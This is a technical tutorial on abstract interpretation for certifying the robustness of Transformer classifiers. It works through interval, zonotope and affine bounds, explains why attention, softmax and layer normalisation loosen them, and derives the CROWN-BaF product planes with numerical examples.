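# Abstract interpretation for verifying Transformer networks

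## What is to be proved, and how abstract interpretation proves it

Abstract interpretation is a technique for proving that a computation behaves as intended on every input in some set, without running it on each of them. It represents the whole set of inputs with one simple shape, such as a box. For each operation in turn, a rule converts the current shape into a new one that contains every value the operation could produce. If every point of the final shape has the desired property, every real output has it too. Computer scientists developed the technique for ordinary programs and later applied it to neural networks. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call it the most popular framework for efficiently analysing realistic deep networks.

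A Transformer is a neural network built on attention, an operation that computes the new value at each position of a sequence from the values at all positions. Transformers underlie today's language models and also classify text and images. Verification methods that work well on simpler networks either produce bounds too wide to be useful when applied to attention or have no rule for it. Researchers have been trying to solve this problem since 2020.

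An *abstract transformer* is the rule for applying one operation to shapes of a given family. The term comes from program analysis and is unrelated to the Transformer architecture. "Transformer" with a capital T always means the network.

### The robustness problem

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Even very accurate classifiers can change their answer after a tiny, deliberate change to the input. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and most verification work tries to prove that none exists near a given input.

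Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$ on input $x$. Take an input $x_0$ that the network correctly assigns to class $c$, and consider every $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ of it. The distance is usually an $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The inputs within reach form the perturbation set, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$. The network is robust on this ball if

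$$\delta_\epsilon \;=\; \min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\min_{i\neq c}\;\bigl(f_c(x)-f_i(x)\bigr)\;>\;0 .$$

The difference $f_c(x)-f_i(x)$ is the margin of the correct class over class $i$. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) posed the problem in this form for Transformers, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) still uses essentially the same form.

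Testing cannot prove robustness, because the ball contains far too many points to check. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, which has $2^{784}$ possible images even if each pixel can take only two values. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) counts more than $10^{1154}$ variants of a single digit when an attacker may brighten 84 of its pixels. A search can disprove robustness by finding an adversarial example, but if it finds none, one may still exist among the points it did not check.

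Computing $\delta_\epsilon$ exactly is possible in principle, but the problem is NP-hard even for simple networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) reports that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours to find the nearest adversarial example for one input to a network of 300 neurons. Most verifiers therefore compute a guaranteed lower bound $\delta^L_\epsilon$ on $\delta_\epsilon$ instead. If $\delta^L_\epsilon$ is positive, so is the true margin, and the proof is complete. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive. The network may have an adversarial example in the ball, or the bound may be too loose, in which case the failure is a false alarm.

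A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can in principle decide every instance, so that it raises no false alarms. Methods built on abstract interpretation are sound, but in their basic form they give up completeness for speed. A proof about real numbers may not hold for the rounded numbers a computer works with, and Singh and colleagues remark that two earlier tools were unsound for this reason. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

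A yes or no at one value of $\epsilon$ is a crude measure, so researchers usually use binary search to find the largest $\epsilon$ at which the verifier succeeds. If it succeeds at 0.01 and fails at 0.02, they try 0.015 next. Each attempt halves the remaining gap, so ten attempts shrink it about a thousandfold. The result is the certified radius, a lower bound on the true safe radius (the distance to the nearest adversarial example). Two verifiers can produce very different certified radii for the same network and input. The one with the larger radius approximates the network's behavior more tightly, but the network itself is no safer, so the certified radius is useful for comparing verification methods.

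### Shapes in place of points

An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a computer can store and manipulate efficiently. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the choice of domain with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. A zonotope, which is a slanted shape with a centre of symmetry, contains seven, and a general polyhedron contains five. Tighter shapes include fewer points outside the original set but require more computation.

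The surplus points can make a proof fail. Suppose the next operation sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(2x_1-x_2,\;x_2)$, and we want to prove that the first output is at least −2. This holds for all four points, but the box also contains the corner (0, 3), where the first output is −3, so the proof with boxes fails. The zonotope excludes that corner, and the proof succeeds.

Formally, let $a$ be a shape, $\gamma(a)$ the set of points in it, and $T^{\#}_f$ the abstract transformer for an operation $f$. The abstract transformer is sound if

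$$\{f(x) : x\in\gamma(a)\}\;\subseteq\;\gamma\bigl(T^{\#}_f(a)\bigr)\quad\text{for every shape } a .$$

If the rule for each operation is sound, then applying the rules one after another is sound for the whole network, however deep it is. This makes the approach easy to extend, because a new kind of layer needs only a new rule. However, any slack that one rule introduces becomes part of the input to the next, so errors carry forward through the network. A method that bounds each operation separately and then chains the bounds is called a per-operation relaxation.

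### Three domains on one small network

A small network from Singh and colleagues shows how the main domains differ. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. The first layer forms two sums and passes each through a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero:

$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\quad z_2=x_1-x_2,\quad r_1=\max(0,z_1),\quad r_2=\max(0,z_2).$$

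The next layer computes $s=r_1+r_2$ and $d=r_1-r_2$. The exact range of $s$ is [0, 2]. When both ReLUs are active, $s$ equals $2x_1$, which is at most 2. When only one is active, $s$ is the sum of two numbers that are each at most 1.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in [−2, 2], so $r_1$ and $r_2$ lie in [0, 2], and $s$ lies in [0, 4]. The upper bound on $s$ is twice its true maximum. To reach 4, both ReLUs would have to output 2 at once, but the first requires $x_2=1$ and the second requires $x_2=-1$. IBP does not capture this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately.

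A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Neurons can share noise symbols, which captures how their values depend on one another. The example starts with $x_1=e_1$ and $x_2=e_2$, which gives exactly $z_1=e_1+e_2$ and $z_2=e_1-e_2$ because zonotopes lose no precision on linear operations.

The ReLU is where the loss occurs. AI2, the first system to apply abstract interpretation to networks at scale, cut the shape into a positive and a negative part and then joined the two results, which was slow and imprecise. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), replaced this with a direct formula in a system called DeepZ. If the input $z$ ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, the output is

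$$r=\lambda z+\mu+\mu\,e_{\text{new}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad \mu=\frac{-ul}{2(u-l)} .$$

Geometrically, two parallel lines of slope $\lambda$ enclose the bent graph of the ReLU, and the fresh noise symbol covers the gap between them. With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ come to 0.5, so

$$r_1=0.5+0.5e_1+0.5e_2+0.5e_3,\qquad r_2=0.5+0.5e_1-0.5e_2+0.5e_4 .$$

The two $e_2$ terms cancel in the sum $s=1+e_1+0.5e_3+0.5e_4$, so its range is [−1, 3]. The upper end has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower end is worse than with intervals because the lower of the two parallel lines goes below zero, although a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative.

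**Affine bounds.** An affine bound drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. Each neuron gets one linear expression that lies everywhere below it on the given range and another that lies everywhere above it. For a ReLU with $l<0<u$, the upper one is the chord $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. For the lower one, any line $\lambda z$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is sound. Singh and colleagues, whose system bears the name DeepPoly, choose between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ according to which leaves the smaller area between the lines. In the example there is a tie and they take zero:

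$$0\le r_1\le 0.5z_1+1,\qquad 0\le r_2\le 0.5z_2+1 .$$

Putting in the range of each ReLU straight away would give [0, 4] again. The gain comes from waiting. Back-substitution replaces each neuron by its bounding expression, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs are left, and puts in numbers at the very end:

$$s=r_1+r_2\;\le\;0.5z_1+0.5z_2+2\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3 .$$

The variable $x_2$ has dropped out along the way, and the lower bound stays at 0.

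An upper bound on $d=r_1-r_2$ needs an upper bound on $r_1$, which has a positive coefficient, and a lower bound on $r_2$, which has a negative one, so $d\le 0.5z_1+1-0=0.5x_1+0.5x_2+1$. A lower bound on $d$ needs the opposite bounds, so $d\ge 0-(0.5z_2+1)=-0.5x_1+0.5x_2-1$. In the same way, at every step through a deep network, we bound an expression from above by replacing each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper expression and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower one. To bound the expression from below, we do the reverse.

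At the end there remains a linear function $w^\top x+b$ of the inputs, and its extreme value over a ball has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon}\bigl(w^\top x+b\bigr)=w^\top x_0+b+\epsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball the dual is the $\ell_1$ norm, because the worst input moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its coefficient's sign, which adds $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual for an $\ell_1$ ball is the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The minimum has the same form with a minus sign before $\epsilon$. In the example $x_0=(0,0)$ and $\epsilon=1$, so the upper bound on $d$ is $1+(0.5+0.5)=2$. Over a Euclidean ball of radius 1 it would be $1+\sqrt{0.5}$, about 1.71.

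Zhang and colleagues described this scheme in 2018 under the name CROWN, for ReLU and for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. DeepPoly followed in 2019. It formulates the same kind of bounds as an abstract domain and guards against rounding errors.

The example network outputs two class scores, $y_1=\max(0,s)+\max(0,d)+1$ and $y_2=\max(0,d)$, and the claim to prove is that class 1 always scores higher. The term $\max(0,d)$ appears in both scores and cancels in the margin $y_1-y_2$, but only if the verifier bounds the margin as a single expression. A verifier that bounds each score separately finds that $y_1$ is at least 1 and $y_2$ is at most 2. It can then conclude only that the margin is at least −1, so it raises a false alarm.

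| | Exact range | Intervals | Zonotope | Affine bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] |
| Margin $y_1-y_2$ | [1, 3] | [−1, 7] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] |

The interval bound on the margin comes from subtracting the separate ranges of the two scores. Folding the subtraction into the last layer's weights would let intervals prove the claim in this case, but it wouldn't tighten the range of $s$. Zonotopes and affine bounds both prove the claim, and the affine lower bound happens to be exact.

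For each ReLU, the lower lines with $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ are both sound, and keeping both would give a tighter bound than either alone. But with two lower lines per neuron, a sum of $k$ neurons has $2^k$ possible lower expressions after one substitution, which is too many to handle in layers with hundreds of neurons. Affine bounds therefore keep a single lower line for each ReLU, and a poor choice of line loosens every bound computed from it.

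These methods scale well on ReLU networks. DeepZ proved robustness for 97 per cent of test digits at $\epsilon=0.1$ on a network with 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average. That network had been trained to be provably robust, which makes verification much easier.

### One layer of a Transformer

Most Transformers in the verification literature are encoders, which read a whole sentence at once and suit classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A sentence of $n$ words enters as a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows. Each row is the embedding of one word, a vector of $m$ numbers that the network learned for that word.

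An encoder layer first multiplies $X$ by three learned weight matrices to get the queries $Q=XW_Q$, the keys $K=XW_K$ and the values $V=XW_V$. Each word thus has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Attention combines them:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The product $QK^\top$ is an $n\times n$ table of scores. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of word $i$'s query with word $j$'s key, and it determines how much word $j$ counts in the new vector for word $i$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax then turns each row of scores $t_1,\dots,t_n$ into positive weights that add up to 1, with weight $j$ equal to $e^{t_j}/\sum_k e^{t_k}$. Multiplying by $V$ replaces each word's vector with a weighted average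 of all the value vectors. Real Transformers run several such attention heads side by side, each with its own weight matrices, and combine the results.

The residual connection adds the layer's input $X$ back to the output of attention. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of each word's vector from its entries, divides them by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Next, the feed-forward part, a small network with a ReLU between two linear maps, acts on each word separately and has its own residual connection and normalisation. The layer repeats $N$ times, and a final pooling step condenses the matrix into a vector of class scores.

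The rules above cover linear maps, residual connections and ReLUs. Attention poses a new problem because it multiplies queries by keys, and softmax weights by values, and both factors in each product vary at once under a perturbation.

### A perturbed word as a ball

Words are discrete, so there is no such thing as a slightly changed word in the sense of a slightly darker pixel. The verification literature gets around this by perturbing the embedding. Shi and colleagues select a set $P$ of positions in the sentence. At each of these positions the embedding may move anywhere within an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original vector, and all other embeddings stay fixed. The final step of back-substitution carries over with one dual-norm term for every perturbed word. If the margin's lower bound has come down to $\sum_k w_k^\top x^{(k)}+b$, where $x^{(k)}$ is the embedding at position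 $k$ and $x_0^{(k)}$ its original value, then

$$\delta^L_\epsilon=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k^\top x_0^{(k)}+b-\epsilon\sum_{r\in P}\|w_r\|_q .$$

Liu and colleagues suggest that such a proof relieves the concern about any synonym attack within the region. This is logically correct, because if the embedding of "superb" lies within the certified radius of "excellent", replacing "excellent" with "superb" at that position cannot change the answer. The proof does not cover synonyms whose embeddings lie outside the region, and how many fall inside depends on the embedding table and on the radius that the verifier can certify.

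Robustness on the whole ball can also be too strict a requirement. Nearly all points in the ball are vectors that don't correspond to any word, and the network may fail on one of them while handling every real substitution correctly. The verifier is then right not to certify the ball, even though an attacker limited to real words couldn't exploit the failure. Distance between embeddings also doesn't always match difference in meaning. If a word with the opposite meaning lies inside the ball, robustness would require the network to ignore a change that should matter. The ball doesn't cover inserting or deleting a word, because either one changes the number of rows in $X$.

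## Why methods built for feed-forward networks fail on attention

A verification method can fail on attention in three ways. It may have no rule for one of the operations, so it cannot propagate a shape past that operation. It may have a sound rule for every operation but produce bounds too loose to prove anything. Or its bounds may be tight enough but take more time or memory to compute than is available. A missing rule is the easiest problem to fix, because interval arithmetic supplies a sound rule for almost any operation, but the resulting bounds are usually too loose.

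### Products of two perturbed quantities

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that most verification techniques were developed for networks that contain only affine maps and element-wise activation functions. An affine map multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, while an element-wise function, such as ReLU, takes one number at a time. Attention also multiplies pairs of perturbed quantities together, which Shi and colleagues call cross-nonlinearity.

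Tangents and chords can bound many functions of one variable, but the same method does not work for products. The exponential, for example, curves upward everywhere, so any tangent line lies below it and any chord lies above it between its endpoints. The graph of $xy$ is a saddle, which curves upward along one diagonal and downward along the other. The product minus its tangent plane at $(x_0,y_0)$ is $(x-x_0)(y-y_0)$, which takes both signs around that point, so the plane is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

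Products also occur in some older architectures. In 2019, Ko and colleagues bounded them for recurrent networks by running a gradient-descent search for each bounding plane. Shi and colleagues judged this too slow for Transformers. For a sentence of 32 words with 256 numbers per word, one attention layer performs about half a million multiplications, and each could need its own search.

The problem already appears with one query entry $q$ and one key entry $k$ that depend on the same perturbation $d$:

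$$q=1+d,\qquad k=1-d,\qquad -0.5\le d\le 0.5 .$$

The product is $qk=1-d^2$, which lies in [0.75, 1]. Shared perturbations like this one arise whenever a word attends to itself, because its query and key come from the same embedding.

Interval bound propagation records only that $q$ and $k$ each lie in [0.5, 1.5]. The extreme products of two intervals occur at their endpoints, and the four combinations here give 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.25. The interval for the product is therefore [0.25, 2.25], eight times as wide as the true range.

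The intervals don't capture the fact that $q+k$ always equals 2. The product could reach 2.25 only if $q=1.5$ and $k=1.5$ together, but the first requires $d=0.5$ and the second requires $d=-0.5$. Reaching 0.25 would require the same contradictory values of $d$, with the signs swapped. The only possible endpoint combinations pair a large factor with a small one, and both give 0.75. The claim that the product stays below 1.5 is true, but the interval method would raise a false alarm.

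Shrinking the perturbation makes the interval looser relative to the true range. If $d$ ranges over $[-r,r]$, the interval for the product has width $4r$, while the true range has width $r^2$. The interval is therefore 8 times too wide at $r=0.5$ and 80 times too wide at $r=0.05$. This example is extreme because the effects of $d$ on the two factors cancel to first order, whereas they usually cancel only in part.

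Intervals have a rule for multiplication but lose the link between the factors. A zonotope keeps this link by representing the factors exactly as $q=1+0.5e$ and $k=1-0.5e$, with the same noise symbol $e$ in both. But their product is $1-0.25e^2$, and a zonotope allows only weighted sums of noise symbols, not squares. The rules for linear maps and ReLUs can't turn this expression back into a zonotope. Affine bounds have the same problem, since they describe both factors exactly in terms of $d$ but the product is not affine in $d$.

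Multiplying weights by values can cause the same problem. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, constructs a case with two words in which moving one word raises its score and lowers its value, so its highest value comes with its lowest attention weight. A method that bounds weights and values separately must allow for the highest value with the highest weight, a combination that no input produces. Ataei also proves that the query-key product alone makes finding the exact worst case of one attention head NP-hard when both words vary within boxes.

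### The softmax in four steps

The softmax weight $e^{t_j}/\sum_k e^{t_k}$ is a quotient, and affine bounds on a quotient are hard to find directly. To check that a plane lies below a function, one has to find the smallest gap between them. For a product, the smallest gap always occurs at a corner of the box of input ranges, so checking four corners is enough. Shi and colleagues give an example of a quotient for which it lies in the interior. The simple way around this is to break the softmax into operations that a verifier can handle one at a time: exponentiating each score, adding the results, taking the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplying it by the exponential of the score in question.

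With two scores, each anywhere in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the following.

| Step | Interval |
|---|---|
| Exponential of each score | [0.37, 2.72] |
| Sum of the two exponentials | [0.74, 5.44] |
| Reciprocal of the sum | [0.18, 1.36] |
| Weight, as exponential times reciprocal | [0.07, 3.69] |
| True range of the weight | [0.12, 0.88] |

The upper bound in the table is 3.69, although an attention weight can never exceed 1. Every step is exact for the ranges it receives except the last, which treats its two factors as independent even though $e^{t_1}$ appears in both the numerator and the sum in the denominator. The weight could reach 3.69 only if $e^{t_1}$ were 2.72 in the numerator and 0.37 in the denominator at the same time.

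The error grows quickly with the range of the scores. For $n$ scores that each range over $[-w,w]$, the upper end of the naive interval is $e^{2w}/n$. Two scores in [−2, 2] give an upper bound of 27.3 on a weight whose true maximum is 0.98.

For a single weight, a little algebra removes the problem. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $e^{t_j}$ gives

$$\frac{e^{t_j}}{\sum_k e^{t_k}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq j}e^{t_k-t_j}} .$$

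The weight is largest when $t_j$ is at the top of its range and every other score is at the bottom of its own, and smallest in the opposite case. Ataei states these bounds in closed form, and they are exact whenever the scores range independently over intervals. In the example, the upper bound is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88.

However, this formula yields two numbers, and back-substitution requires an expression in the scores. If the verifier substitutes numbers for the weights, it can no longer trace the output back through them to the perturbed words, so terms can't cancel later as they did in the ReLU example.

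Affine bounds on the separate steps keep that chain intact but create another problem. The natural lower bound for the exponential on [−1, 1] is its tangent at the midpoint, $1+t$, which reaches 0 at $t=-1$. A verifier using this line gets a lower bound of 0 for the sum of the exponentials, and so no finite upper bound for the reciprocal. On any wider range centred on zero, the line drops below 0, and the lower bound for the sum becomes negative. The 2020 method of Shi and colleagues moves the point of tangency to keep the line positive. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, use the logarithm of the sum instead, and list as an advantage that their softmax rule does not collapse on wide ranges of scores.

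### Weights that no longer add up to one

Even exact intervals for the individual softmax weights omit the constraint that the weights in a row add up to 1. In the two-score example, each weight lies in [0.12, 0.88], so the intervals allow both weights to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88. Their sum could then be anywhere between 0.24 and 1.76.

Suppose the two words have fixed values 10 and 11. The output is a weighted average of these values and lies between 10.12 and 10.88, but from the intervals alone, the verifier can conclude only that it lies between 2.5 and 18.5.

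If the values are 0 and 1, the same intervals give an output range of [0.12, 0.88], which is exact. The two cases differ only by a constant of 10 added to both values. That constant adds exactly 10 to the real network's output, because the weights sum to 1, but in the relaxation it can add anything between 2.4 and 17.6. The bounds therefore get looser as the values move away from zero, even if the values barely differ from one another, and the definition of attention does not keep them close to zero.

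When the values are fixed, treating the softmax and the weighted average as one operation avoids the loss of precision. Ataei notes that the largest output over a box of scores can then be found by sorting the values. The output is largest when the words with the largest values have the highest scores in their ranges and all the others have the lowest, so one only has to find where to divide the sorted list. In the example, the largest output is 10.88. This is difficult to apply to a real Transformer because the values vary together with the scores, and a per-operation relaxation has already separated the steps.

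### Every position depends on every other

Back-substitution through a layer that acts on each word separately, such as a Transformer's feed-forward layer, gives an expression for a neuron at position 5 that involves only position 5. In a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, each step involves the current word and the previous state. Back-substitution through attention gives an expression for a single neuron that involves every position in the sentence.

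When bounds are propagated back through attention, the coefficients that link two layers form one matrix for each pair of positions. For a sentence of 32 words with 256 numbers per word, roughly the size that Shi and colleagues worked with, a layer that treats the words separately needs 32 matrices, with about 2 million coefficients. Attention needs 1,024 matrices, with about 67 million coefficients. For a text of 512 words, it needs about 17 billion coefficients, which take up about 69 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format. These counts cover either the lower or the upper bounds, between a single pair of layers.

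The verifier also has to run a separate back-substitution for every intermediate layer, because it can choose a bounding line for a nonlinear operation only once it knows the range of that operation's inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that the number of matrices grows with the square of the sentence length times the square of the number of sub-layers. Doubling the sentence length therefore roughly quadruples the work.

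"Robustness Verification for Transformers" (2020) compares the older methods on networks with hidden layers shrunk by 75 per cent so that full back-substitution could run. Full back-substitution took 140 to 181 seconds, while pushing affine bounds forward through the network took 12 to 15 seconds. But the certified radii from full back-substitution were 20 to 72 per cent larger on average, because going back lets positive and negative weights cancel before the verifier takes absolute values. Users of the older methods thus had to choose between heavy computation and looser bounds. The paper's own method combines the two directions.

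### Division by a perturbed standard deviation

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean is linear, so zonotopes and affine bounds lose no precision. Dividing by the standard deviation is harder because the standard deviation depends on the same entries as the numerator, much as the softmax denominator does.

A vector with two entries shows the effect. Let $x_1$ lie in [0.5, 1.5] and $x_2$ in [−1.5, −0.5]. The first entry exceeds the mean by $(x_1-x_2)/2$, which is also the standard deviation, so the normalised first entry is always 1. Interval arithmetic bounds both the numerator and the denominator by [0.5, 1.5], which gives [0.33, 3] for the quotient. If each entry may move by 1 instead of 0.5, the lower bound on the denominator reaches 0 and the quotient has no upper bound. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, which keeps the bound finite but very large.

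Shi and colleagues trace the looseness of affine bounds to the squares inside the standard deviation. Once the range of an entry's deviation from the mean includes 0, the affine lower bound on its square is 0. A larger perturbation makes this happen for more entries, which lowers the lower bound on the standard deviation and raises the upper bound on the output. In their one-layer network for Yelp restaurant and business reviews, the average certified radius in the Euclidean norm was about 0.1 per cent of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer, compared with 48 per cent when they removed the division by the standard deviation.

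They therefore left out the division in the networks for their main experiments, which barely affected accuracy. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, made the same change for the same reason. Certificates obtained this way are sound, but they apply only to the modified network, not to a Transformer with standard layer normalisation.

### Looseness that compounds with depth

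Errors carry forward through any network, but attention also magnifies them. The scores are products of queries and keys, so wide ranges for the queries and keys produce still wider ranges for the scores. The softmax then exponentiates the scores, so the width of their ranges has an exponential effect, as the jump from 3.69 to 27.3 showed.

Shi and colleagues measured how this affects interval bound propagation on Yelp reviews. They perturbed one word at a time and compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the model's answer. They found that word by trying every word in the vocabulary. The averages below use the Euclidean norm.

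| Layers | Certified radius with intervals | Distance to the nearest answer-changing word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 1.090 |

The distance to a word that changes the answer stays almost the same as layers are added, so by this measure the deeper networks are no more fragile. The certified radius, however, shrinks about 1,400-fold with the second layer and about 300-fold with the third. Part of the gap between the two columns may reflect real fragility, since a vector that matches no word could change the answer at a shorter distance, but that can hardly explain why the certified radius shrinks so much with each layer.

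A radius of 0.00000000071 is too small to matter in practice. If a computer stores an embedding entry larger than about 0.01 as a 32-bit floating-point number, no other such number lies within that distance of it. The method is sound, but it is so loose that its certificate covers hardly anything beyond the original sentence, which one could check by running the network.

The interval radii were also identical for the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, because the smallest box around a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is the same cube in all three cases. A method that starts by bounding each coordinate separately therefore discards the shape of the perturbation set before the first layer. In 256 dimensions, the corners of that cube are 16 times as far from the centre as the surface of the Euclidean ball.

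The first layer is easier than the others for another reason. Suppose that only one word in a 32-word sentence varies. In the first attention layer, the score between any two other words is fixed. A score between the perturbed word and another word has one varying factor and one fixed factor, so it is linear and an affine method handles it exactly. Only one of the 1,024 scores, the perturbed word's score with itself, is a product of two varying quantities. The first layer then mixes information from the perturbed word into every position, so from the second layer on, as Huang and colleagues observe, every position varies, and all 1,024 scores in each attention head are products of two varying quantities.

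Experiments have stayed small partly for this reason. Huang and colleagues tested networks of up to three layers, whereas GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve. They attributed the three-layer limit to current verification techniques and their GPUs. They also left out sentences with more than three perturbed words, because the certified radii would have been too small to compare methods usefully.

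### Exact solvers

Complete methods avoid looseness altogether. The two main families are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers. Both work on ReLU networks because a ReLU has two linear cases. For each ReLU, a yes-or-no variable records whether it is active, and once all of these variables are fixed, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve.

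Neither the softmax nor a product of two variables can be split into a finite number of linear cases, so the standard encodings do not apply. Liao and colleagues avoided the softmax by studying Transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute that also produces non-negative weights summing to 1. They still had to handle the products, which required a more general kind of solver that accepts quadratic constraints.

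Even if an encoding existed, computing time would be an obstacle. In the worst case, each ReLU whose state is uncertain doubles the number of cases to check. One could approximate each product in attention by several linear pieces, but with half a million products in a single layer, this would require at least hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no variables. Huang and colleagues conclude that exact methods do not yet scale to Transformers the size of BERT, a widely used pre-trained encoder.

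## The first affine bounds for attention (2020)

Shi and colleagues presented the first verifier for Transformers in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They extended the affine bounds of CROWN with two things that attention requires: a formula for the planes that bound a product, and an order of substitution that avoids most of the coefficients linking pairs of positions. Later papers call the method CROWN-BaF, where BaF stands for "backward and forward".

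### Planes for a product

Suppose $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ lies in $[l_y,u_y]$. Then $x-l_x$ and $y-l_y$ are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out and moving everything except $xy$ to the other side gives

$$(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad xy\;\ge\;l_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xl_y .$$

The right-hand side contains no product of variables, so it is a plane, and it lies below $xy$ everywhere on the box. For an upper bound, use $u_y-y$, which is also at least 0, in place of $y-l_y$:

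$$(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad xy\;\le\;u_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xu_y .$$

Both inequalities hold for any signs of $x$ and $y$. Their coefficients come directly from the endpoints of the two ranges, so the verifier needs only a few arithmetic operations per product, whereas the older method for recurrent networks ran a search.

The derivation also gives the gap between $xy$ and the lower plane, which is exactly $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$. The gap is zero along the two edges of the box where $x=l_x$ or $y=l_y$, and it grows towards the opposite corner, where it equals the product of the two ranges' widths. If one factor is fixed, its range has zero width and the plane is exact.

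Shi and colleagues chose these planes because no other plane has a smaller mean gap, meaning the average distance between the bound and the true function over the box. For the lower plane, the mean gap is

$$\frac{(u_x-l_x)(u_y-l_y)}{4}.$$

No lower plane has a smaller average gap to $xy$ over the box. A plane's average height over a box is its height at the centre, which is also the average of its heights at any two opposite corners. A lower plane is at most $l_xu_y$ at the corner $(l_x,u_y)$ and at most $u_xl_y$ at the corner $(u_x,l_y)$, so its average height is at most $(l_xu_y+u_xl_y)/2$. Subtracting this from the average of $xy$, which is the product of the two midpoints, gives the expression above. The paper's longer derivation reaches the same optimum by considering which edge of the box the plane touches.

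Any plane that passes through those two corners and stays below $xy$ has the same mean gap, so the argument doesn't single out one plane. The paper's appendix derives a second pair of planes by starting from the upper end of the range of $x$. This pair has the same mean gap as the first, and the paper uses the first for simplicity. Huang and colleagues later observed that every weighted average of two planes with equal mean gaps also has that mean gap, and this observation became the starting point for bounds with adjustable parameters.

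### The planes on the running example

In the running example, $q=1+d$ and $k=1-d$, with $d$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Both factors range over [0.5, 1.5], and the true product $1-d^2$ lies in [0.75, 1]. Putting the factors' ranges into the formulas gives all four planes.

| Starting inequality | Bound on $qk$ | In terms of $d$ | At worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(q-0.5)(k-0.5)\ge0$ | $qk\ge0.5q+0.5k-0.25$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
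| $(q-0.5)(1.5-k)\ge0$ | $qk\le1.5q+0.5k-0.75$ | $1.25+d$ | 1.75 |
| $(1.5-q)(1.5-k)\ge0$ | $qk\ge1.5q+1.5k-2.25$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $(1.5-q)(k-0.5)\ge0$ | $qk\le0.5q+1.5k-0.75$ | $1.25-d$ | 1.75 |

CROWN-BaF uses the top two rows, so it bounds the product by [0.75, 1.75], where intervals gave [0.25, 2.25]. The lower bound is exact because $q$ and $k$ have equal coefficients, which makes $d$ cancel. In the upper bound the coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5, so $d$ cancels only partly.

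The claim that the product stays below 1.5 still fails at this radius. For a general range $[-r,r]$, the planes give

$$1-r^2\;\le\;qk\;\le\;1+r^2+2rd\;\le\;1+3r^2 ,$$

so they prove the claim up to $r=0.41$, while intervals prove it only up to $r=0.22$. In truth the claim holds for every $r$. The planes are $4r^2$ apart at worst, four times the true width of $r^2$ however small the perturbation. At $r=0.05$ the planes give [0.9975, 1.0075] and the interval is [0.9025, 1.1025].

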